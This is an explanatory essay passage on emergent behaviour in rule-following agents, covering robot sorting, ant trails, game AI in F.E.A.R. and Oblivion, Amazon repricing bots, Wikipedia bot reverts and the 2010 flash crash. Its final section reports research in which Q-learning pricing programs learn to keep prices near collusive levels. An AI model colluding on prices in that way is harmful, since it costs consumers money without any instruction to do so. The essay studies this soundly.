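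The sorting depends on the direction from which robots arrive. A robot can approach a cluster only from outside, so it always pushes its frisbee inwards. It leaves a ringed frisbee where it hits something, but drags a plain one back out along the same path. After hundreds of visits, the ringed frisbees have built up in the middle and the plain ones around the edge. With no ringed frisbees in the arena, the plain ones formed only loose groups, which broke up after some tens of minutes and formed again elsewhere.

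Sorting is a good candidate for an *undesigned end*. It isn't written into any of the rules, the designers did not intend it when they wrote them, and it appeared in all five runs, though from the second run onwards they were hoping for it. The evidence that the robots can recover from disturbance is weaker, because every run began with evenly spaced frisbees and nobody scattered a finished cluster to see whether the robots would sort it again. For ants, Holland and Melhuish quote a description by Deneubourg and colleagues of something close to this test. When someone tips the contents of a nest onto a surface, the workers quickly carry the brood to shelter and sort it into separate piles, as before. It isn't known how they do this, and Holland and Melhuish offer their pull-back rule only as a candidate. In *Algorithms for Building Annular Structures with Minimalist Robots*, Wilson, Melhuish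 and colleagues later tried three mechanisms for sorting objects into rings as ants do.

Holland and Melhuish wrote the rules but still had trouble predicting the results. They tested whether the robots could separate the two kinds of frisbee more simply by dropping every plain one immediately and clustering only the ringed ones. After 18 hours there was still no single cluster, only mixed groups that kept forming and dispersing near the wall. Next they had the robots decide at random whether to pull a frisbee back, whatever its kind. They expected a loose, shifting group but got a tight cluster of 40. In hindsight, this happened because it was still easier to leave a frisbee on a cluster than to take one off.

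### Walls, tape and crowds

The argument for a single pile does not determine where the pile will form. As a cluster grows, its edge gets flatter and harder to clip, and a straight wall has no curve. Song and colleagues therefore compare walls to very large clusters. When their robots drove straight and turned at random after a bump, most clusters formed against the wall in all three runs. They also note that Maris and te Boekhorst counted any cube that ended up against the wall as "lost".

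Beckers and colleagues had avoided the problem with a wall that gave way a little, so that a robot could get its scoop behind a puck. Holland and Melhuish used rigid walls and varied the chance that a robot would keep its frisbee when it reached a wall. When the robots always kept it, a central cluster formed after 6 hours and 35 minutes. When they kept it half the time, all the frisbees were at the edge within 40 minutes, but they had not formed a single cluster when the run ended at 11 hours. At 88 per cent, four out of six runs ended with a cluster against the wall and two with a cluster in the middle, even though the rules and the starting arrangement were the same. Holland and Melhuish ran the other settings only once each, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

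They could also move the cluster to the wall without changing the program. They disconnected two of each robot's three forward sensors and put translucent tape over the third, so that the robot detected the wall only when it hit it nearly head-on. When it hit at a shallower angle, it reacted as if it had run into a frisbee and dropped its load there. All three runs ended with 40 frisbees in one cluster against the wall. Someone who knew only the rules would have expected the cluster in the middle. Being able to read a scripted agent's rules is an advantage, but explaining what robots like these do also requires knowing how their sensors work.

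Song and colleagues dealt with the wall by changing how the robots moved. Some robots, called diggers, kept close to the wall and prised boxes away from it by striking their corners. Others, called twisters, did the same but then headed back across the arena, often taking boxes with them. Two twisters and three diggers produced a large central cluster in all three runs. One twister and four diggers once gathered all 20 boxes in 25 minutes, the fastest time of any group, but failed in another run. Five diggers freed plenty of boxes but rarely moved them to the middle.

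Extra robots can also do harm. Beckers and colleagues found that a group of four robots had about 100 more meetings in 20 minutes than a group of three. A typical meeting occupied two robots for 4 seconds, so the additional meetings used up more than 13 of the 20 minutes of robot time that the fourth robot added. Two robots that met beside a cluster could also break it up as they turned away from each other, because avoiding obstacles took priority over dropping pucks. In Holland and Melhuish's much larger arena, the number of collisions per robot rose only slowly and steadily, even with 13 robots.

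A designer can use the same feedback to choose where a cluster forms. Beckers and colleagues put a large saucer in the arena as the start of a cluster, and three robots gathered the pucks around it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than they usually took. The experimenters then tested a plate against a saucer. When they stopped the run after 300 minutes, the plate was on top of most of the pucks, and the robots were gradually pushing the saucer towards it.

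### Ant trails that find a short cut, and trails that close

A foraging ant that has found food lays pheromone as it walks, and other ants follow the scent and add to it. The pheromone evaporates, so a trail fades unless ants renew it. In the double-bridge experiment, the only route between nest and food is a bridge that divides into a short branch and a long one. At first the ants use both branches, but those on the short one complete their trips sooner, so pheromone builds up faster there. Before long, most of the ants usually take the short branch.

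The early lead grows because, as Beckers and colleagues explain, a stronger trail attracts more than its proportional share of ants. Suppose the ants divide according to the square of the amount of scent, and the short branch has 20 units and the long one 10. Proportional choice would send 67 per cent of the ants down the short branch. Squaring the amounts gives 400 and 100, so 80 per cent take it instead. These ants add more scent to the short branch, while the long branch loses followers and its scent evaporates. No ant needs to compare the two lengths or even walk both branches.

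Beckers and colleagues say that the winning trail is "usually" the best one, because small chance differences at the start can decide the outcome. A head start can also decide it. If the long branch already has 30 units of scent when a short branch opens, and the first few ants leave 3 units there, the squares of these amounts are 900 and 9. About 99 per cent of the ants will stay on the long branch and keep renewing its scent. In this model, the colony finds the shorter route from an even start but cannot easily switch to it later. An observer who saw only the even start might think the ants prefer short routes.

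Following a trail can kill army ants. They are nearly blind and depend on the scent of the ants ahead. If a group loses contact with the main column, its leading ants may come across the group's own trail and follow it, which closes the trail into a loop. Each lap adds scent, so the ants become less and less likely to leave, and an ant that strays a little will probably meet the scent again and rejoin. They can go on circling until most of them have died of exhaustion, though each ant is doing what would normally lead it to food or back to the column.

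## Game characters that choose their own means: F.E.A.R. and Oblivion

An ant on a trail has no record of the route its colony settles on, but some video-game characters have a goal that a programmer wrote down, such as killing the player or eating lunch. The program works out the steps towards that goal while the game is running. This raises the questions of whether anyone foresaw those steps and what happens when they trigger other characters' rules.

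The best-known cases come from two games. F.E.A.R., a shooter that Monolith Productions released in 2005, impressed players with soldiers who seemed to outmanoeuvre them. Bethesda's role-playing game Oblivion (2006) became famous for stories about townspeople who robbed and killed one another over trifles. One of F.E.A.R.'s developers published an account of how the soldiers worked, and players have pieced together many of Oblivion's rules using the game's editing software, so in both cases we can compare what people saw with what the program did.

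### Goals, actions and a planner

Game programmers often control a character with a finite state machine, which is a set of states such as "attack" or "search" with hand-written rules for switching between them. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) describes problems with this approach in an earlier Monolith game, No One Lives Forever 2. Each goal contained its own state machine and shared no information with the others. If the player shot a man who was working at a desk, the man finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and only then fell to the floor, because only the "work" goal had a record that he was sitting down. When the team decided late in development that characters should turn on the lights in dark rooms, they had to revisit every goal's state machine.

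F.E.A.R. kept a state machine but cut it to three states, one for moving to a place and two for playing an animation. Orkin remarks that game characters only move and play animations. Taking cover, for example, is running somewhere and then ducking. The difficult part is choosing where to run and which animation to play. Monolith used a *planner* to make these choices, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal state. The method, which Orkin calls goal-oriented action planning, closely resembles STRIPS, a planning system developed at Stanford in 1970.

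In this method, a goal is a state of the world, such as the target being dead. An action has preconditions, which must hold before a character can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A loaded weapon is a precondition of attacking and an effect of reloading. A soldier with an empty gun will therefore reload and then attack, although nobody wrote a rule putting those actions in that order.

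Because the goals are separate from the actions, characters with the same goals can behave very differently. Orkin gives a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier walks through a warehouse until he sees the player and opens fire. The assassin runs through it under a cloaking device, clings to a wall, and jumps down to attack with his fists. The rat has no action that could kill anybody, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat keeps patrolling.

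The planner represents the world as a short, fixed list of values, such as whether the target is dead and whether the weapon is loaded. The list has room for only one weapon and one target, which other parts of the program select. Some facts, such as whether a safe escape route exists, take too long to calculate constantly, so the program checks them only when evaluating an action that depends on them.

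Each action also has a cost, and the planner uses A* to find the sequence with the lowest total. This is the same algorithm that finds paths across the map for the characters in Dwarf Fortress, except that each step in the planner is an action that leads from one state of the world to another. Orkin's example is a hungry character who can order a pizza at a cost of 2 or bake a pie at a cost of 8. She orders the pizza if she has both the phone number and the recipe, but bakes the pie if she has only the recipe.

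### How an empty purse can make a thief

The following example comes from neither game. A character starts at home, and its goal is to have eaten. It has five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bakery | None | At the bakery | 2 |
| Buy a loaf | At the bakery, has money | Has a loaf, money spent | 1 |
| Steal a loaf | At the bakery | Has a loaf | 6 |
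| Do a day's work | At home | Has money | 10 |
| Eat | Has a loaf | Has eaten | 1 |

The planner can work backwards from the goal. Only "eat" produces the state "has eaten", and eating requires a loaf. Two actions, "buy" and "steal", supply a loaf, and both require the character to be at the bakery. If the character has money, it can walk, buy and eat for a total of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, or walk, steal and eat for a total of 2 + 6 + 1 = 9. It buys the loaf because that plan has the lower total.

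If the character has no money and nothing else changes, a precondition for buying is false, so the character has to work first. That raises the honest plan's total to 10 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 14. The plan that includes theft still totals 9, which is now lower, so the character steals. No rule makes poor characters steal, and the character has no dishonest trait that poverty brings out.

A designer who dislikes this result might raise the cost of stealing. With money, the character buys as long as stealing costs more than 1. Without money, it steals as long as stealing costs less than 11. Between those two figures, the character steals only when it has no money, so a tester who always gives it a few coins will never see it steal. Above 11, a character without money works instead, if work is available. If the designer removes that action, or another character closes the workshop, the only plan left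 includes theft, and the planner will choose it even if stealing costs 1,000, because costs rank the available plans without ruling any out.

Stealing a loaf is hardly an undesigned means, because somebody wrote that action and any careful designer would foresee the theft in a table with five rows. Such plans get harder to foresee as the table grows. Orkin says that conventional techniques could have produced any single behaviour in F.E.A.R., but that the way all the behaviours combined had become unmanageable. With a planner, programmers don't have to write out the combinations by hand, so nobody may ever look at them all.

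### The blocked door

In Orkin's main example of problem solving in F.E.A.R., a soldier on patrol walks through a door, sees the player and starts shooting. In a second run, the player stands against the door and holds it shut. The soldier tries to open it and fails, so the planner makes a new plan, and the soldier kicks the door. When that fails, he dives through a window, which brings him close enough to hit the player.

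After each failure, the program records the obstacle in a working memory that all the character's goals and actions share. Without this record, the planner would start from the same facts and produce the same plan, and the soldier would keep pushing at the door for as long as the player stood there.

The soldier's behaviour is goal-directed because he pursues the same end by three routes and recovers when someone blocks the first two. Unlike the rules that produce the detours of Brooks's robot, the planner takes the goal into account, and it picks the window because a plan that includes it reaches the goal. When none of his actions leads to the goal, the soldier can presumably also give up in an orderly way, as the rat does, and switch to a less important goal.

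It is less clear that the window is an undesigned means. Monolith's level designers had to fill each space with opportunities for the characters, and Orkin's list of these includes furniture for cover and glass windows to dive through. The soldiers could dive only because the developers had given them an action for it. Nobody scripted the sequence of opening, kicking and diving, but the developers had put in both the windows and the dive, so they are unlikely to have been surprised when a soldier combined them. This is a mild case of undesigned behaviour, perhaps a step beyond the dwarves who walk around obstacles.

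The soldiers can also make plans only from the actions on their list. If the player could block the window too, a person in the soldier's place might throw a grenade into the room, wait silently for the player to come out, or set fire to the building. The planner can use any of these only if someone has already written it as an action and described its effects in terms the planner uses.

### Flanking that no one ordered

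Players also saw F.E.A.R.'s soldiers work as a team. Some of this teamwork was real. A coordinating program regularly groups nearby soldiers into squads, and each squad can carry out one of four simple manoeuvres:

- Soldiers without good cover run to it while a comrade fires at the player.
- The squad moves to cover nearer the player, again with one member firing.
- The squad advances in single file, with the last soldier facing backwards.
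- The soldiers split into pairs and search the rooms of an area.

The squad program sends orders, but following them is only one of a soldier's goals, and others can outrank it. If the player throws a grenade at the cover a soldier is running towards, the soldier may flee instead, and the manoeuvre fails.

Orkin then lists more complex squad behaviours, such as flanking, coordinated strikes and retreats, and admits that F.E.A.R. had none of them. The flanking that players saw came from the search for cover. When the player's fire makes a soldier's position unsafe, the squad program can order him to another, chosen from a list of nearby cover that his own sensors keep up to date. If a solid wall blocks the way to the only valid position on that list, he takes a back route and comes out on the player's side of the wall, which looks to the player like a flanking attack.

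An apparent pincer attack has a similar explanation. The squad program orders the soldiers to move up, and each goes to the next available cover closer to the player. If there are obstacles in the middle, some soldiers arrive from the left and others from the right. Orkin reports that retreats came about in much the same way.

Adding a crate to the level would show the difference between this and deliberate flanking. If the crate gave good cover on the soldier's own side of the wall, a soldier looking for cover could run to it and stay there, while one trying to flank the player would still go round the wall. On Orkin's account, the goal of F.E.A.R.'s soldiers is to reach cover, and the flanking is a side effect of where the cover is.

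Orkin's list of opportunities for the characters also includes several entrances "for flanking", so Monolith did intend soldiers to come at the player from the side. It built rooms in which they often would, without writing the tactic into the soldiers' rules. Flanking was therefore a result the designers wanted, like Reynolds's flocks. Part of the tactic was in the layout of the rooms, so a programmer reading only the soldiers' code would not have found it.

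Orkin's team also gave the soldiers spoken lines so that players would take their coordination as intentional, and preferred exchanges between two soldiers to remarks by one. When a soldier is wounded, for example, another asks how he is, and he answers. A soldier who stays under fire because he has no better cover shouts "I've got nowhere to go!", which makes his failure to move look like a considered judgement. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements, although the game has no mechanism for sending any. The player soon meets more enemies, as he would have done anyway, and assumes that they are the reinforcements.

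One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only gave each other orders but carried them out. He was partly right, because the soldiers often did act on orders, but those orders came from the squad program, which selected the spoken lines only after it had selected the soldiers' actions. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards F.E.A.R.'s soldiers will keep hearing dialogue that fits that view. The dialogue is poor evidence for it, because Monolith wrote the lines to have that effect, and in the case of the reinforcements the intention exists only in the dialogue.

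### Oblivion's schedules and its honesty score

Oblivion's townspeople have jobs and homes, and they follow daily routines under a system Bethesda called Radiant AI. A character has a list of instructions, called packages, for activities such as eating or wandering. The Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *AI Package*, written by people who modify the game, explains that the game can select a package when its scheduled time has come and all its conditions are true.

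The most consequential package directs a character to eat. According to the Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Eat Package*, the character needs an ingredient that restores fatigue. If it has none, it tries to buy one, kill for one, steal one or find one. If it still has no food, it wanders and searches again from time to time. The wiki describes no action costs and no search through long sequences of actions, so this is closer to a fixed list of fallbacks than to F.E.A.R.'s planner. The character still chooses its own means in a limited sense, because the package does not specify which food to take or from whom.

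Another package, called Find, is even more general. The Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Find Package* explains that the character goes to a place, lists the suitable targets within a certain distance, then walks to each and "activates" it. Depending on the target, this can mean picking up an object, opening a container, sitting on a chair or attacking a creature. If the target is a person, the same instruction can lead to a conversation or a deadly fight, depending on whether the character already dislikes them.

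Whether a character steals depends on a score from 0 to 100 called responsibility. The usual rule, given in *Oblivion:Responsibility* on the players' wiki UESP, is that a character with a score of 30 or less will steal whatever it needs to complete an action. The page's example is Ongar the World-Weary, who regularly steals food in a tavern in the town of Bruma. The Oblivion ConstructionSet Wiki's *Responsibility* puts the limit slightly lower, at scores below 30.

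The true rule may be different again. In a discussion on UESP's *Oblivion talk:Responsibility* (2007), one player reports seeing a character with a responsibility of 50 steal. Another later changed characters' scores with the game's command console and concluded that they steal when their sneaking skill is higher than their responsibility. By his account, a character with a responsibility of 99 and a sneaking skill of 100 steals, but one with a responsibility of 100 never does. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this. The two rules could be tested with a character that has a responsibility of 20 and a sneaking skill of 10, which should steal under the usual rule but not under his.

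In the same discussion, a player reported that a guard in his castle, with a perfect score of 100, was taking grapes from the crate where the player kept his supplies. The tester checked the castle in the editor and found that it had no registered owner, so taking the grapes did not count as theft in the game.

### The woman who died for a loaf of bread

City-Swimmer lives in the town of Bravil, sells training to the player and has a responsibility score of 30 or less. She eats three times a day, once at home and twice in town, and players often found her dead. Their reports, collected in UESP's *Oblivion talk:City-Swimmer* (2009), are anecdotes rather than controlled tests, but several people saw the same thing in the released game and some experimented.

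At mealtimes, the eating package sends her to look for food. If she has none, her low score allows her to steal, by taking food that belongs to someone or picking a pocket. If somebody reports her, the guards come to arrest her. According to UESP, a player in this position can pay a fine, go to jail or resist arrest, but other characters can only pay or resist. Many of them can't afford the fine, so they resist, and the guards kill them.

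The fines for the player show how small the original offence can be. The fine for stealing an object is half its value, rounded up, and the fine for picking a pocket is 25 gold pieces, whatever was in it. If a similar scale applies to City-Swimmer, she is fined a coin or two for taking a cheap loaf from a shelf but 25 for taking it from somebody's pocket. A player who cannot pay serves one day in jail for every 100 gold pieces. The rules become deadly in combination because, apart from a few scripted scenes, only the player can go to jail instead of paying.

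In June 2009, a player found City-Swimmer dead with a stolen loaf on her. In December, another watched several guards back her against a wall and kill her. The captain of the town watch joined the fight and seems to have struck her own men by accident, and they killed her too. The player tried to prevent the deaths by loading a saved game from five minutes earlier. City-Swimmer died again each time, although the captain usually survived. A third player saw City-Swimmer pick a beggar's pocket and the beggar call the guards.

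In May 2010, a UESP editor called Krusty tried to find out who was putting her in danger. He saw her walk past a man who had no food and steal a loaf from Ursanne Loche. The guards came, but this time she got away. Krusty suggested that the player could protect her by taking Ursanne's bread first. That same day, she stole from Cosmus the Cheat instead, and the guards killed her. Cosmus was carrying food he had just stolen from a beggar's bag, as he always did.

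Krusty's tests show that getting food is a real goal of the character. She can reach it from different places in town and through different victims, and removing one source would only send her to another. But theft counts as a designed means here, because a rule explicitly permits low-scoring characters to steal. The designers probably did not foresee which thefts would happen or what would follow.

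Her death looks more like an undesigned end. No rule makes guards execute hungry people, and Bethesda probably did not mean a trainer to die over a loaf. Yet nothing in the town pushes her back towards death after she escapes it. When one player left food at the bottom of the dock stairs, she was still alive three or four game days later. The deaths after reloading the saved game all started from the same situation five minutes earlier, so they show that the sequence repeats, not that the town reaches the same end from many starting points.

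There is a simpler reason why so many players found her dead. If each meal away from home carried an illustrative 30 per cent risk of death, her chance of surviving ten such meals, or five days, would be 0.7¹⁰, about 3 per cent. Each time she escapes the guards, she faces the same risk at the next meal. An outcome that cannot be undone becomes almost certain if the risk keeps coming back, whether or not anything is working towards it. In the terms used for the cats in Dwarf Fortress, her death is a recurring side effect.

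### What is known about the famous stories

The most widely repeated stories about Radiant AI are more dramatic than City-Swimmer's, but the evidence for them is weaker. The best-supported one comes from a developer, who reported that during testing, characters addicted to a drug killed the merchant who sold it. If his account is accurate, this is the clearest example in either game of characters choosing a means nobody designed. The designers gave the addicts the goal of getting the drug and probably expected them to buy it.

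The released game apparently cannot produce this. According to a technical reconstruction of Radiant AI published on a blog in 2025, the characters have no needs and, contrary to the modders' claim, don't buy food they lack. If the reconstruction is right, the released game has neither the craving that the story depends on nor the purchases that the popular explanation assumes, in which the addicts ran out of money. The eating package would not make addicts seek the drug either, since it looks only for ingredients that restore fatigue. This doesn't show that the developer was wrong, because his report is first-hand evidence about an unfinished version that outsiders cannot run and that may have had different rules.

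The reconstruction also conflicts with a common description of the system. GamesBeat's *Dimming the Radiant AI in Oblivion* describes Radiant AI as imitating the effects of scarce resources and individual needs. City-Swimmer's timetable fits the reconstruction better than it fits this description. She looks for food because it is noon, not because some measure of hunger has risen. A character with a need would keep looking, but Krusty expected her to return to her normal routine at two o'clock even if she had failed to eat.

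So money also has a different role than in the bakery example, where taking away a character's coins turns it into a thief. In Oblivion, if characters cannot buy food, having no money makes theft fatal rather than causing it. UESP's advice is consistent with this. It recommends leaving food near a character to prevent stealing, and bribing the character so that it has gold to cover any fine.

In another story, one character had to rake leaves and another had to sweep paths, but somebody gave each the other's tool. One then killed the other to get the right one. Nobody has traced this story to a developer, but the documented rules make it plausible. Characters with low scores steal items they need for an action, and the eating package lists killing as one way to obtain food. A similar rule for tools could lead a character to kill for a broom. The killing would also be an undesigned means to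 a designed goal, sweeping.

The last story is probably invented. A guard on duty became hungry and left his town to hunt in the forest. The other guards went after him to arrest him for leaving his post, and with no guards in town, the residents looted the shops. The guard could have gone hunting, since even law-abiding characters can kill creatures for food, according to the modders' wiki. But UESP's list of crimes does not include leaving one's post, so the other guards would have had no reason to follow him. The looting is even harder to explain. Under the documented rules, a character steals because it lacks something that its current package requires and its score permits theft. Nothing in those rules would make honest residents start stealing because the guards had left, and City-Swimmer stole in a town full of guards.

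## Independent scripts that react to each other: prices, edits and trades

Bethesda wrote both the rule that sent City-Swimmer out for bread and the rule that sent guards after thieves, so its testers could have run the two together. Online shops, Wikipedia and financial markets are also full of scripts that react to one another, but these scripts belong to different people. Each owner usually tests a script without access to anyone else's, and can change it at any time without telling the others. Even if the owners cooperated, 100 scripts would give them 4,950 pairs to test.

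A script that is sensible alone can behave quite differently in a pair, because the other script reacts to its output and that reaction becomes its next input. This is the same closed loop as in Braitenberg's carts, except that half of it runs through someone else's program. Such a loop can keep moving in one direction, swing back and forth, or settle. If it settles on a state neither owner chose and returns there after being disturbed, that state starts to look like a collective goal.

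### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. The site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

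In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes a pricing pattern he worked out by repeatedly reloading the book's page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from someone else, so it needed a price well above the competition. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's script would settle at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06.

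Against each other, neither script ever stops. One round of both multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, a rise of about 27 per cent:

price after n rounds = starting price × 1.2684ⁿ

Two rounds from $2,198,177.95 give about $3,536,675, and Eisen recorded $3,536,675.57. Ten rounds multiply the starting price by 10.78, which gives the book's peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, dates the price war that Eisen watched to 8–18 April, which fits ten daily rounds. If the two scripts had started from a more ordinary price, such as $135, they would have needed 51 rounds to reach the same peak. At one round a day, that would have taken about seven weeks without either seller looking at the page.

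On 19 April, somebody evidently noticed, because profnath's price fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. The prices then began to climb again from this lower level, whereas scripts with a target price would have returned to it. By 23 April, the price had reached $237.19, according to Anderson (2011) in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. The old formulas would have taken bordeebook's price from $134.97 to $171, $217 and $275, skipping $237.19, so at least one seller had probably changed something.

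After the disturbance, the pair restored only the ratio between the two prices, which bordeebook's owner had designed. Nothing held the prices at a particular level. If the two factors multiply to more than 1, prices rise without limit, and if they multiply to less than 1, prices sink towards zero. Prices stay where they are only if the product is exactly 1. The two sellers' rules therefore formed a runaway loop that had no goal beyond the sellers' own.

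Eisen thought his laboratory could not have stumbled on the only example. In the comments on Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022), readers traced the price of another book, which was about $11 until November 2020 and spiked to $38,000 the following July. They also found two copies listed at over $33,000, priced 91 cents apart. That looks like one seller's script undercutting the other's price, though no commenter identified the sellers' formulas.

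### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's bots are scripts that volunteers run to fix links, remove vandalism and do other repetitive jobs. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. In a revert, one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts.

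Tsvetkova and colleagues note that bots make far more edits than people do and that a smaller share of those edits are reverts, which makes the comparison with humans less damning. The researchers still regarded the exchanges between bots as fights. They found that most involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and they blamed the fights on the lack of any formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

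*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) re-examines the edits to find out what each bot had been doing. One case is the supposed feud between two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, which had featured in press coverage of the earlier study.

When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect that sends readers to the new one. If someone renames the article again, the oldest title leads to a redirect instead of the article. Bots look for these chains (A → B → C) and replace them with A → C. In February 2009, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Within five hours, Xqbot had pointed an old redirect to the new title. Seven months later, another editor took the spaces out, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code, pointed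 the redirect back. By the usual computational measures, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, and two dozen other redirects to the same article were also "reverted" within minutes.

The two bots were doing the same job, and any disagreement was between human editors, only about a dash. The bots are a good example of goal-directed behaviour because they restore redirects so that each leads straight to its article, whichever title people choose and whichever bot gets there first. Their owners designed them to do this, and the result seemed surprising only because the corrections were counted as fights.

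Geiger and Halfaker found that fixing redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8 per cent of the bots' reverts of one another in articles. For the English Wikipedia, they also counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same article:

| Reverts between the two bots on one article | Number of reverts | Share of all bot–bot reverts |
|---|---|---|
| One, with no reply | 228,198 | 93.2% |
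| Two | 13,012 | 5.3% |
| More than two | 3,583 | 1.5% |

This seems to contradict the finding of Tsvetkova and colleagues that bots return each other's reverts more often than people do. The two results may be compatible, because that study followed each pair of bots over time, apparently across all the articles where they interacted. Two bots that tidy up after human editors will sometimes edit in one order on one page and in the opposite order on another. Over hundreds of pages, their reverts balance out and look like a long two-sided dispute, even if neither bot ever reverts the other back on the same page.

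Some bots do fight. In each of the two longest fights, each bot reverted the other 41 times on a single article. Even the 1.5 per cent in the bottom row is an upper limit, because it can include harmless exchanges, such as one bot adding a notice when an administrator locks a page and another removing it when the lock expires. When two bots have incompatible rules, each restores its own version, and the page alternates between them until an owner or an administrator stops one of the bots. Unlike the book's price, this loop does not grow, but the pair still has no goal of its own, only the two conflicting goals that the bots were designed to pursue for the same piece of text.

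Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they observed ended in 2013, when Wikipedia moved its links between languages to a central database called Wikidata. A bot called Addbot then removed the old links, which other bots had maintained for years. In 20 days it undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to the English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's bot approval group had discussed and approved the job beforehand, so treating every revert as conflict would wrongly make this the worst bot war on record.

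### The crash of 6 May 2010

In Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, an interviewer asked Taha Yasseri, who co-wrote the first bot study, about sudden crashes in automated trading. He replied that Wikipedia's bots share a purpose and aren't competing with one another. Trading programs do compete, and on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 they helped to send the Dow Jones index of American shares down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes.

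Two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, investigated and soon noticed a firm that had done nothing but sell between 2.32 and 2.51 that afternoon, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. Their final report, published that autumn, described a trader who sold 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect an existing holding of shares against a fall. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the value of the sale at $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that placed orders at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished within 20 minutes.

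The rule makes sense in a calm market. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, so a seller who keeps to a small share of the volume should not move the price much. But volume can also rise because fast trading programs are passing the same contracts among themselves. If they pass on each contract five times within a minute, the sale of one contract adds five to the volume, and the selling program responds by selling 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 of a contract more. Those sales add volume in turn, and total selling comes to 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 times the original amount. If the programs passed on each contract twelve times, each contract sold would lead to the sale of 0.09 × 12 = 1.08 more, and the selling would speed up every minute until the program had nothing left to sell. These numbers are illustrative, but the condition for runaway selling is the same as in the Amazon case, where the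 loop escalated because its two factors multiplied to more than 1.

The regulators drew a similar lesson, warning in an extract reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) that selling programs and other trading algorithms can interact in ways that quickly "erode liquidity", leaving too few people willing to trade near the current price. They add that high volume does not reliably indicate liquidity when prices are moving sharply. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the regulators described two liquidity crises, the first in the E-mini and the second in individual shares.

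People have argued about the cause ever since. *Flash Crash report released* expresses doubt that a $4.1 billion sale could do so much damage, and the regulators' lesson refers to a market already under stress. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, in his case large sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the next year, but that doesn't settle how much his orders mattered. The question is hard partly because a loop has no single cause. The sale gave other programs more contracts to pass around, and this trading increased the harm the sale did.

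The Dow closed 348 points down, having recovered about two thirds of its loss. Markets can correct such falls because investors who think a share is worth $40 will tend to buy it at $30, which pushes the price back up. But their estimates change with the news, and no one can say what level this buying was pushing the market as a whole towards that afternoon. During the fall, the selling outweighed this buying. Exchanges can also break such a loop from outside by halting trade.

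### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Pricing algorithms are a stronger candidate for a collective goal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simulated firms sell similar products, and a separate program sets each firm's price. The programs learn their pricing rules by trial and error instead of following a script, but the experimenters can read the finished rules as easily as if someone had written them.

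Each program uses a method called Q-learning. It can choose among 15 prices, and it remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For every combination of situation and price, it stores an estimate of the profit it can expect from then on, which makes a table of 3,375 numbers. After each sale, it updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

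The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. The program earns 0.3 and arrives in a situation where the highest estimate for any price is 5.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. Because the estimate has risen, the program is slightly more likely to choose that price the next time it is in the original situation.

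At first, the programs choose prices at random, then they choose the price with the highest estimate more and more often. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely, a program still made about 13.5 per cent of its choices at random after half a million periods. Neither program has instructions to cooperate or a way to send messages, and the formula does not include the rival's profit.

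The experimenters compared the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, the firms' joint profit is as high as possible. They then defined

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across the learning settings they tried, the average gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

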